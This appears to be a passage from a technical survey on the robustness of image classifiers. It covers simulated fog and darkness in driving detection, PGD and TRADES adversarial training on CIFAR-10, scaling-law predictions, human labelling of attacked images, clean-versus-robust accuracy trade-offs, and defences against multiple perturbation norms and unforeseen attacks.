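The fine-tuned networks' weak point was colour, as all of them did worse on a scheme absent from training. The network trained on random shapes in two colour schemes coped best, and it beat the others by 18% on masks whose shape, spacing and colours were all new. Varied training therefore helped with an unfamiliar combination, but the test covers only one family of artificial patterns.

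### Driving in bad weather

Combinations of disturbances matter most in practice for driving, but much of the evidence still concerns single conditions. In 2019, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues tested object detectors on street scenes using the corruption types of ImageNet-C. Averaged over corruptions and severities, an ordinary detector kept about a third of its clean score. Adding copies of the training images repainted in the textures of artworks raised this to nearly half, with almost no loss on clean images. All the corruptions were simulated and applied one at a time, and the averages don't show how much of the score remained at the highest severity.

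Simulated fog can differ from real fog in an important way. The fog in ImageNet-C is a cloudy pattern laid over the whole picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Simulations for driving usually use a physical model. If $J$ is the brightness of an object in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog and $d$ the distance, the camera receives

$$I=J\,e^{-kd}+A\,(1-e^{-kd}),$$

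where $k$ is the density of the fog. At $k=0.02$ per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 150 metres, a car 30 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%.

The same model shows how fog and darkness can interact. Suppose the edge of the distant car differs from the road by 0.3 in brightness and the sensor adds noise of 0.02. In clear daylight the edge is 15 times as strong as the noise. Fog alone reduces this ratio to about 2, and darkness that cuts all brightness to a tenth, with the same sensor noise, reduces it to 1.5. A detector can still find the edge in either condition by comparing many pixels along it. With fog and darkness together, the edge is only a fifth as strong as the noise. A network that does well in daytime fog and on clear nights may therefore miss the car on a foggy night, and training on each condition separately would not restore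 the missing signal.

Laser scanners supply their own light, so combining them with cameras should help at night. In 2023, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 27 kinds of simulated corruption to camera and scanner data. Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to image corruptions, and those that combined both sensors were generally more robust. But a detector that relies on both sensors can do badly when one fails. In the same year, Chongjian Ge and colleagues presented MetaBEV, whose training included cases with one sensor missing. It did much better than an earlier combined detector when the scanner's signal was absent, but they had also changed the network's design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

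In a small example with traffic signs, a gain carried over between datasets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* learned a model of darkening from one collection of signs and used it to train classifiers for another. A developer with few dark pictures of the relevant signs could do the same. Darkening was again the only disturbance.

### Corner cases

Real corner cases are hard to study because they are rare. Suppose that 1% of a car's camera frames show fog and 0.1% come from a failing camera, independently of each other. Both then occur together in one frame out of 100,000. Measuring accuracy on such frames to within about 6 percentage points takes about 300 examples, so a random sample would need about 30 million frames. If damp weather causes some of the camera faults, the combination is more common than multiplying the two rates suggests.

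Researchers sometimes deliberately collect images that a network gets wrong. ImageNet-A contains labelled photographs selected from a larger download because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 performed close to chance on this set. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Accuracy initially fell less on new photographs collected without such a filter, but later networks recovered that loss much more slowly.

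Taori and colleagues mention a similar case in language, a test of common-sense reasoning that its makers had filtered in the same way. When the test appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, reached 86%. Pictures that defeat one network are mostly evidence about that network, so a developer who wants to know how a new network handles corner cases has to look for its failures separately.

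## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10: gains, costs and the predicted ceiling

Researchers have developed adversarial training mainly on CIFAR-10, usually against attacks that can change each colour value by up to 8/255. Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy at this limit rose from 44% to 73.7%.

### Projected gradient descent

Adversarial training needs a harmful change for every image it uses, so the search for one has to be fast. The usual choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD. A common version works as follows:

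1. Change every colour value of the image by a random amount of up to 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 values.
3. Raise a value by 2/255 if its gradient is positive, and lower it by 2/255 if its gradient is negative.
4. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, move it back to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
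5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds in total, then update the network's weights using the resulting image.

In symbols, with $\alpha=2/255$ and $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

For example, a pixel value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may move between 92 and 108. If it starts at 97 and its gradient stays positive, it goes to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection reduces it to 108.

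Step 3 doesn't depend on how steep the slope is, because each value has its own allowance and even a slight slope makes it worth using in full. For a linear classifier, a single step of 8/255 would find the worst case exactly. In a deep network, the slopes vary as the input changes, so several small steps usually find a more harmful change than one large step. Ten steps of 2/255 cover 20/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16/255 from any starting point. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step that includes this search takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

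### Why the method outlasted its rivals

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard for both attack and training. PGD follows gradients, so it can stop at a local maximum and miss a much worse change elsewhere. To see how often this happens, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the searches ended at changes that were far apart but raised the loss by nearly the same amount. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would find much worse changes, so a network trained against PGD should withstand all such attacks. The experiment can't rule out a rare, much worse change that gradients don't lead to.

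As in their MNIST experiments, robust networks had to be considerably larger than ordinary ones, because the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole box around each image. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly under a PGD attack with full access to the network, and more than 64% under weaker attacks without that access. AutoAttack, which came out three years later, lowered the 46% by only 2 points, to 44.0%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers.

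Most other defences of the period did much worse. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that Mądry's defence was the only one to survive an earlier series of attacks with full access to the network. Many of the others had only masked their gradients, by adding random elements or steps that can't be differentiated. A PGD-trained network has no such component for an attacker to bypass.

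Published defences on the leaderboard vary widely in how well they hold up. A network that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, and 7.4% once evaluators restarted one of the attacks 30 times. A network with a penalty on its Jacobian scored 0.3%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' penalty on changes in the gradient held up better, scoring 38.5% compared with their reported 41%.

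### The TRADES loss

PGD training uses only attacked images, so a single loss has to serve both clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two goals. An image counts as a robust error if the network misclassifies it even without an attack, or if the network classifies it correctly but some allowed change alters the answer. These cases don't overlap, so

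$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. Suppose a network that distinguishes cats from dogs gives a cat picture a 90% probability of being a cat, and an attack lowers this to 60%. The ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.23. With $\beta=5$, the second term is about 1.13, more than ten times the first, so training will mainly make the answer more stable. The second term doesn't contain the correct label $y$, so it penalises only instability.

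Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two terms with a line divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can move every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a clean error and a robust error of 50%. However, the attack in this example changes the point's true class. The example therefore shows that a budget can be too large for the data, but not that a trade-off exists when the correct answer stays the same.

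Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack later reduced it to 53.1%, which was still 9 points above the accuracy of Mądry's network.

### Robust overfitting and the need for data

Part of the progress after 2017 came from stopping training earlier. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the test images peaks during adversarial training and then declines, while it continues to rise on the training images. This problem is usually milder in ordinary training of large networks. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training, stopped near the peak, matched almost all the more complicated methods of the time. On RobustBench, their network scores 53.4%, about the same as the TRADES network, although theirs is twice as wide.

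Overfitting is a sign of too little data, and theory suggests that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a simple model, and *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) restates their result. In the model, the points in each class are scattered with Gaussian noise around a mean, $\theta^*$ for one class and $-\theta^*$ for the other. At a suitable noise level, a single example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt d/\log d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.

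To see why, suppose the mean has 3,072 entries of plus or minus 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7. The simplest classifier uses one labelled example as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the errors largely cancel over 3,072 inputs, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every input by 0.5 exploits the errors in all the weights at once and reduces the classifier's accuracy to about 2%. If the weights are instead the average of ten examples, accuracy under the same attack is above 99.9%.

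### From 44% to 73.7%

The table below lists the main steps on RobustBench. All the networks are wide residual networks, and the two numbers in the third column are their depth and width. None used extra photographs.

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES (budget slightly below 8/255) | 34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
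| 2020 | Early stopping | 34-20 | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| 2020 | Weight averaging and a larger network | 70-16 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | Augmentation and 1 million synthetic images | 70-16 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | 70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and better use of compute | 94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

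Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, which developers use for testing. After each training step, it moves slightly towards the current weights:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow 0.995\,\bar\theta+0.005\,\theta.$$

The copy is roughly an average over the last 200 steps, which removes much of the random variation between them.

In 2021, Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues found that ordinary data augmentation helps adversarial training a lot when combined with weight averaging, especially if it pastes part of one image into another. Augmentation beyond the usual crops and flips had long seemed to do little. It probably helps by delaying robust overfitting, so that the weights stay good for a long stretch of training and averaging over that stretch improves them further. Without augmentation, the average soon includes weights that have already overfitted.

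Adding data helped even more. Sven Gowal and colleagues' 70-16 network from 2020 reached 65.9% with extra photographs, compared with 57.1% without them. Such photographs don't need human labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), for example, combines TRADES with self-training, in which an ordinarily trained network labels the photographs.

Synthetic images can largely replace the extra photographs. They come from generative models, now mostly diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures like those in their training set. A generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images adds no new observations of cats or ships, but it can supply many plausible pictures between the known ones, so the classifier has to be stable at far more points. The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as their number. A 28-10 network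 reached 63.4% with 100 million images from 2021 and 67.3% with 20 million from the better generators of 2023, although other details of the training may have differed.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks to compare these choices. Without synthetic data, the choice of loss and weight averaging made a large difference. With a million synthetic images, the loss and weight averaging mattered less and network size mattered more.

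The 2024 record, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was still the best result on RobustBench in April 2026. MeanSparse, a newer entry that suppresses small variations in the record network's internal signals, scores higher on AutoAttack, at 75.3%. When evaluators adapted the attack to this extra step, accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below the unmodified network's. A module added in another entry seemed to raise robust accuracy to 71.3%, but attacks computed on the network without the module reduced it to 64.2%.

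### The scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far larger networks and more data could raise the record. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality, 233 combinations in all. With $N$ parameters, $D$ images and perfect synthetic data, their main formula for the loss is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

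The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. $E$ is what remains when the network and the data are both infinite. (The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the step size and the TRADES weight.) For imperfect generators, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. The fit also predicted the results for two held-out generators.

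Compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the formula gives the best balance between the two for any amount of compute. With good synthetic data, parameters should grow as compute to the power 0.48 and images as compute to the power 0.52. With a hundred times more compute, the network should therefore be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger. The previous record network, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7%, was too large by this standard. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% with the same compute.

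Extrapolated to unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images, robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their record network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, about a billionth as many. The larger training run would need a network about 20,000 times bigger and nearly 50,000 times as many images, according to the scaling rule.

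An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is a rough guide at best, and the plateau depends on the chosen formula. The researchers also fitted a simple power law with no constant $E$. For one of the better generators, the two formulas with a constant predict losses of 0.61 and 0.63 at $10^{25}$ operations and a lowest possible loss of about 0.55. The power law predicts 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, so it falls below that supposed limit long before $10^{30}$. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a power law to robust accuracy itself, which also has no plateau. All the fits do agree that further gains from compute alone will be slow and require large increases in compute.

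### People and attacked images

If the plateau is real, one explanation is that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their record-setting network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked images, and the three people then classified the clean versions.

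People's average accuracy on the whole set is 90.5%, assuming they would get the 7,371 attacked images they were not shown right. They were right on about 64% of the images they saw. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters recognised it, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of another object. The other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

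Such changes are within the budget but are not true perturbations because they alter the correct answer. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%.

The study is good evidence that invalid images exist, but weak evidence for their exact number. Its only human raters were three people who knew the purpose of the research. They must also have misclassified 11 to 15% of the clean versions, because Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images. The range depends on whether the 25% means percentage points. These mistakes amount to 3 or 4% of the whole test set, so the attack is responsible for only about 6 of the 9.5 points of human error.

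The close match between 90.5% human accuracy and the predicted plateau is also weaker evidence than it seems, because human accuracy depends on which network the attack targeted. Attacks on an ordinary network rarely change what people recognise, so human accuracy on those images would be higher. Attacks on a network more robust than the current record holder might need to change the images in more meaningful ways, and human accuracy could then fall below 90%.

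Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found only limited similarity between the features that people and robust networks rely on, although images that deceive both suggest some overlap. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers, trained at 4/255, confidently labelled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

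The four networks matched individual people's choices on 48.6 to 51.3% of the pictures, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85 to 87% of the time. The networks' average had to be near 50%, because each picture was made so that two of them would classify it differently, and at most one could match a given person. A network that classified like people would still have scored clearly higher than the rest, and none did. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between two people. The study found no sign that the more robust of these seventeen were closer to human judgement. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within the perturbation budget around natural images, and these pictures lay outside it.

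### The cost in clean accuracy

Networks that withstand attacks usually make more mistakes on clean images. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that this can be unavoidable even with unlimited data. In their model, an input has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that each carry a little information. If there are 3,072 weak features, each with a mean of plus or minus 0.054 depending on the class and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of the weak features identifies the class 99.9% of the time.

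An attacker who can change each feature by 0.108 can reverse the sign of every weak mean, which lowers the accuracy of this average to 0.1%. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is plus or minus 1. A robust classifier therefore has to use the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off between clean and robust accuracy applies to every classifier. In the example, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

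Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real image classes are much further apart than the attack budget. Even the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes differ by about 0.2 in at least one colour value, more than six times the budget of 8/255. Attacks within the budget therefore can't turn two such images into the same image, so some function can classify all of them correctly even under attack. On this view, the trade-off comes from current training methods, which either don't produce smooth enough functions or don't generalise well.

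The distances between images are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem, because points in many dimensions are almost always far apart, even when their classes overlap. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the trade-off is unavoidable, yet samples would also look well separated. With 3,072 noisy features, two inputs from different classes typically differ by about 5 in at least one of those features, nearly 50 times the perturbation budget. The invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study also suggest that some CIFAR-10 pictures lie within 8/255 of an image that people would put in another class.

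The record results over time are better evidence that much of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. As synthetic data improved, clean accuracy rose from 85% to nearly 94% and robust accuracy rose from 57% to almost 74%. If there were a fixed trade-off between the two, one would have had to fall. Too little data can produce what looks like an unavoidable trade-off, as one would expect from Schmidt and colleagues' result.

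Robust networks still have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks, and papers on robustness rarely report this gap in full. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 networks on RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to an ordinary network of the same or similar design | Ten most robust networks: gap to the best ordinary network |
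|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The second column of figures comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, but it is approximate because Bunzel had no published accuracy for the exact design in 94 of 184 cases and used the figure for a related design. The largest gaps are on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. This again points to a shortage of data.

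Some networks now recover part of the lost clean accuracy by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. One such pair on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 69.7%. Wang and colleagues instead reduce the perturbation for training images so close to a class boundary that an attack succeeds with a tenth of the budget. In their tests, this improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robust accuracy, but reducing the perturbation for the other images did serious damage.

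With a further penalty and weight averaging, Wang and colleagues reached 82.8% clean and 51.7% robust accuracy on a small network without additional data, respectively 0.5 and 0.9 points more than the best earlier method in their comparison. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a network of the same design with a million synthetic images and reached 83.5% clean and 56.7% robust accuracy.

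## Adversarially trained networks facing other perturbations

The robust networks in the CIFAR-10 records were trained and tested against the same kind of attack. Perturbations bounded in a different norm, or rotations of the image, can undo most of the gain in robustness.

### One norm in training and another in the test

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, each against attacks in one norm, and then attacked all three in every norm. The last column shows union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if every attack in every norm fails.

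| Trained against | Clean | L-infinity, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The L-infinity network does well against L2 attacks of this size. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image moves each colour value by only 0.009, well inside the L-infinity limit of 0.03 used in training. But an L1 budget of 12 lets the attacker turn 12 colour values from black to white, a much larger change to each value than any in the network's training.

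The L1-trained network is vulnerable even to L1 perturbations. It classifies 69.1% of images correctly under the gradient attack used in its training, but other attacks with the same L1 budget reduce this to 7.9%. So training made it robust to that attack method but not to L1 perturbations of that size in general.

### A theorem on mutually exclusive perturbations

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that, in a simple data model, robustness in one norm rules out robustness in another. The model, taken from Tsipras and colleagues, has one strong feature and many weak ones.

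As in the earlier example, an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.108 can reverse the means of all 3,072 weak features but can hardly change the strong one. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1. Using the same budget on the weak features would shift their sum, typically about 166, by only 2. A classifier can therefore resist the L-infinity attacker by using the strong feature, or the L1 attacker by using the weak ones.

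The proof shows that no clever mixture of the two can resist both. Call the classes cat and dog. After the L-infinity attack on a cat, the strong feature points to cat and the weak ones to dog. After the L1 attack on a dog, the strong feature also points to cat and the weak ones to dog. The two kinds of input have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier answers "cat" on such inputs, and $q$ the probability that it answers "cat" when the strong feature points to dog and the weak ones to cat. With equally common classes, its accuracies under the two attacks are

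$$A_\infty=\tfrac12\,(p+1-q),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12\,(q+1-p),$$

and they add up to 1. The average over both attacks is 50%, the same as for a classifier that always answers "cat". Stronger attacks within the same budgets can only lower it.

A second theorem covers rotations and shifts. The features form a grid, and a small shift can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, which makes it hard to find among the weak ones. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, for example, give $N = 49$. The average error over L-infinity attacks and shifts is at least one half minus a term of order $1/\sqrt N$.

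These results depend on the budgets. If the L1 attacker has a budget below 1, the strong feature keeps its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time under either attack. Real images also don't divide neatly into one strong feature and many weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data and need not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The theorem shows that a conflict is possible, but measuring its size for photographs requires experiments.

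### Conflicts between attacks on real images

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to several perturbation sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$ in two ways. The "average" strategy trains on the worst example found in each set, and the "max" strategy trains only on the worst example overall:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S_i}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_i\,\max_{\delta\in S_i}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big).$$

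The experiments used CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8. A network trained only against L-infinity attacks reached 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and one trained only against L1 attacks reached 66.2% under those. A single network that matched both would therefore reach at most 66.2% when each input could face either attack. On that test, the max strategy reached 61.1%, the average strategy 59.4%, and the network trained only against L-infinity attacks 16.4%. When rotations and shifts replaced the L1 attacks, the max strategy reached 65.7%, compared with an upper limit of 71.0% for a network with no trade-off.

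A loss of about 5 points is far from mutual exclusion. Both strategies reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the networks could satisfy the competing demands on those images. The loss on new images may therefore come partly from having too little training data, as in adversarial training against a single norm.

The conflict was worse on MNIST's handwritten digits. Specialised networks withstood L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks with accuracies of 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8%, but the best single network reached only 52.4% on the union of the three. Part of the reason is that adversarial training itself produced gradient masking. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of 0, and the L-infinity budget was 0.3. The L-infinity network learned filters that ignore pixel values below 0.3, which does defend against that attack. An L1 or L2 attack can raise a pixel above 0.3 and activate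 such a filter, but the filter's gradient is zero below that threshold, so gradient-based attacks fail to find the change.

Under gradient attacks in the L2 norm, this network appeared 78% accurate, more than the network trained against L2 attacks. An attack that didn't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 14%. The networks trained on all three norms learned similar filters. A network that wasn't designed to mask its gradients can therefore still look robust in norms where it isn't. Tests in a new norm should include an attack that doesn't use gradients.

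### Attacks that mix two kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who combines two types of perturbation on the same image, using a share $\beta$ of the budget for one type and a share $1-\beta$ of the budget for the other.

Mixing two additive perturbations gains nothing over the stronger one alone when the classifier is linear. Suppose the full L-infinity budget can lower the score by 8 and the full L1 budget by 10. Half of each lowers it by at most 9, less than the L1 attack alone. This argument fails for a rotation, which doesn't add a fixed pattern to the image, and mixing a rotation or shift with L-infinity noise can provably be stronger than using either alone.

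Results for real networks were similar. For networks trained with the max strategy, accuracy changed as follows:

- **CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1:** 61.1% on the union and 58.0% on mixtures.
- **CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotations or shifts:** 65.7% and 56.0%.
- **MNIST, L-infinity and rotations or shifts:** 83.8% and 62.6%.

Training on each kind of attack separately left the networks vulnerable to combined attacks. Mason and colleagues found the same for corruptions, although here the attacker had only a fraction of each budget.

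### Multi steepest descent

The max strategy runs a complete attack in each norm and then compares the results. Maini and colleagues make the comparison at every step instead. Their method, multi steepest descent, starts from the current perturbation $\delta^{t}$ and computes one candidate per norm $p$:

$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_p\big(\delta^{t}+v_p(\delta^{t})\big).$$

Here $v_p$ is the step that raises the loss most among steps of a fixed size in the $p$-norm, and $\Pi_p$ moves the result back inside that norm's budget. An L-infinity step changes every value by the same amount, an L2 step follows the gradient, and an L1 step changes only a few values. At each of 50 steps, the method keeps the candidate with the highest loss, so one attack can begin with small changes everywhere and end with large changes to a few pixels.

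| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | L-infinity, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Under L-infinity attacks, the new method scores less than 3 points below the network trained only for that norm, and under L2 attacks it outperforms the network trained only for L2. At these perturbation sizes, most of the trade-off between robustness in different norms seems to come from how earlier methods searched for perturbations.

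Multi steepest descent was also easier to tune. On MNIST, it exceeded 50% union accuracy in about 40% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while the max strategy exceeded 40% union accuracy in only a tenth of the settings. They had to reduce the L2 budget in training from 0.5 to 0.3 to get their best CIFAR-10 results from the older strategies.

The size of multi steepest descent's advantage over the max strategy depends on the test. The two methods scored 63.2% and 61.1% respectively on CIFAR-10 under Tramèr and Boneh's smaller budgets, with two norms and a larger network. Both studies attacked only 1,000 test images, so chance could explain a difference of 2 points.

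Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) report in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* that the method also takes about ten times as long to train as fast single-norm methods. To find a faster alternative, they studied the shape of the boundary between classes. Where the boundary is strongly curved, the worst perturbations in different norms point in different directions. Adversarial training flattens the boundary, and in a CIFAR-10 network they found all three types of perturbation concentrated in about 250 of some 3,000 directions.

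One method adds random noise to the input during both training and use, and learns how much noise to add to each colour value. The network otherwise trains only on L-infinity attacks. The method raised union accuracy by 14 to 20 points, from a baseline of 15 to 20%, and added about 10% to the training time. It also made training on ImageNet practical. A ResNet-101 reached 35% union accuracy there, with attack budgets of 2/255 in the L-infinity norm, 2 in L2 and 72 in L1.

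Patil and colleagues still called 47% the state of the art on CIFAR-10 in 2021. In 2024, Enyi Jiang and Gagandeep Singh reported 53.3% after using their method, RAMP, to fine-tune a network that was already robust in one norm. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP reached 44.6%. They used AutoAttack, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 47%. Progress on the union has been much slower than on the single-norm record, which passed 70% in 2023.

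### Attacks absent from training

Union training requires developers to know which attacks to expect. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) set out to measure what happens when developers don't know, using six attacks that the networks had not trained on: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise.

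The weather attacks differ from the corruptions in ImageNet-C because the attacker chooses the details. In the snow attack, the attacker optimises the brightness and direction of the flakes. Random snow had little effect on the classifiers, whereas lighter snow with optimised flakes caused confident errors.

A fixed distortion size could make one attack look harmless and another devastating, so Kang and colleagues use six sizes for each attack $A$ and compare the network with specialists:

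$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

ATA is the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against that same attack at that size. A score of 50 means the network is half as accurate as one trained against the attack. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity attacks | Mean score against the six unforeseen attacks |
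|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

L-infinity training at 4/255 tripled the mean score on unforeseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by under 3 points, so Kang and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences give little robustness to such attacks is harsh. But raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the score on the L-infinity attack by 17 points and lowered the score on unforeseen attacks by almost 5, so a developer who measured only L-infinity robustness would have chosen the network that handled unforeseen attacks worse.

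### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compared 16 defended networks on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks include several norms, small spatial distortions, colour changes and JPEG changes. Like Kang and colleagues, they divide a network's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy known for that attack. They then report both the average and the minimum of these ratios:

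$$100\times\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad 100\times\min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},$$

where $h$ is the network and $P$ runs over the 180 attacks.

The average had improved with newer defences, but in the worst case all 16 networks did worse than random guessing. This is possible because an attacker steers the network towards wrong answers. A program that always answers "cat" can't be steered, and it is right 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. The minimum is a very strict measure because a single bad result among 180 decides it. It is the right measure against an attacker who can choose the method, but it is too pessimistic for a network that only encounters a few of these perturbations.

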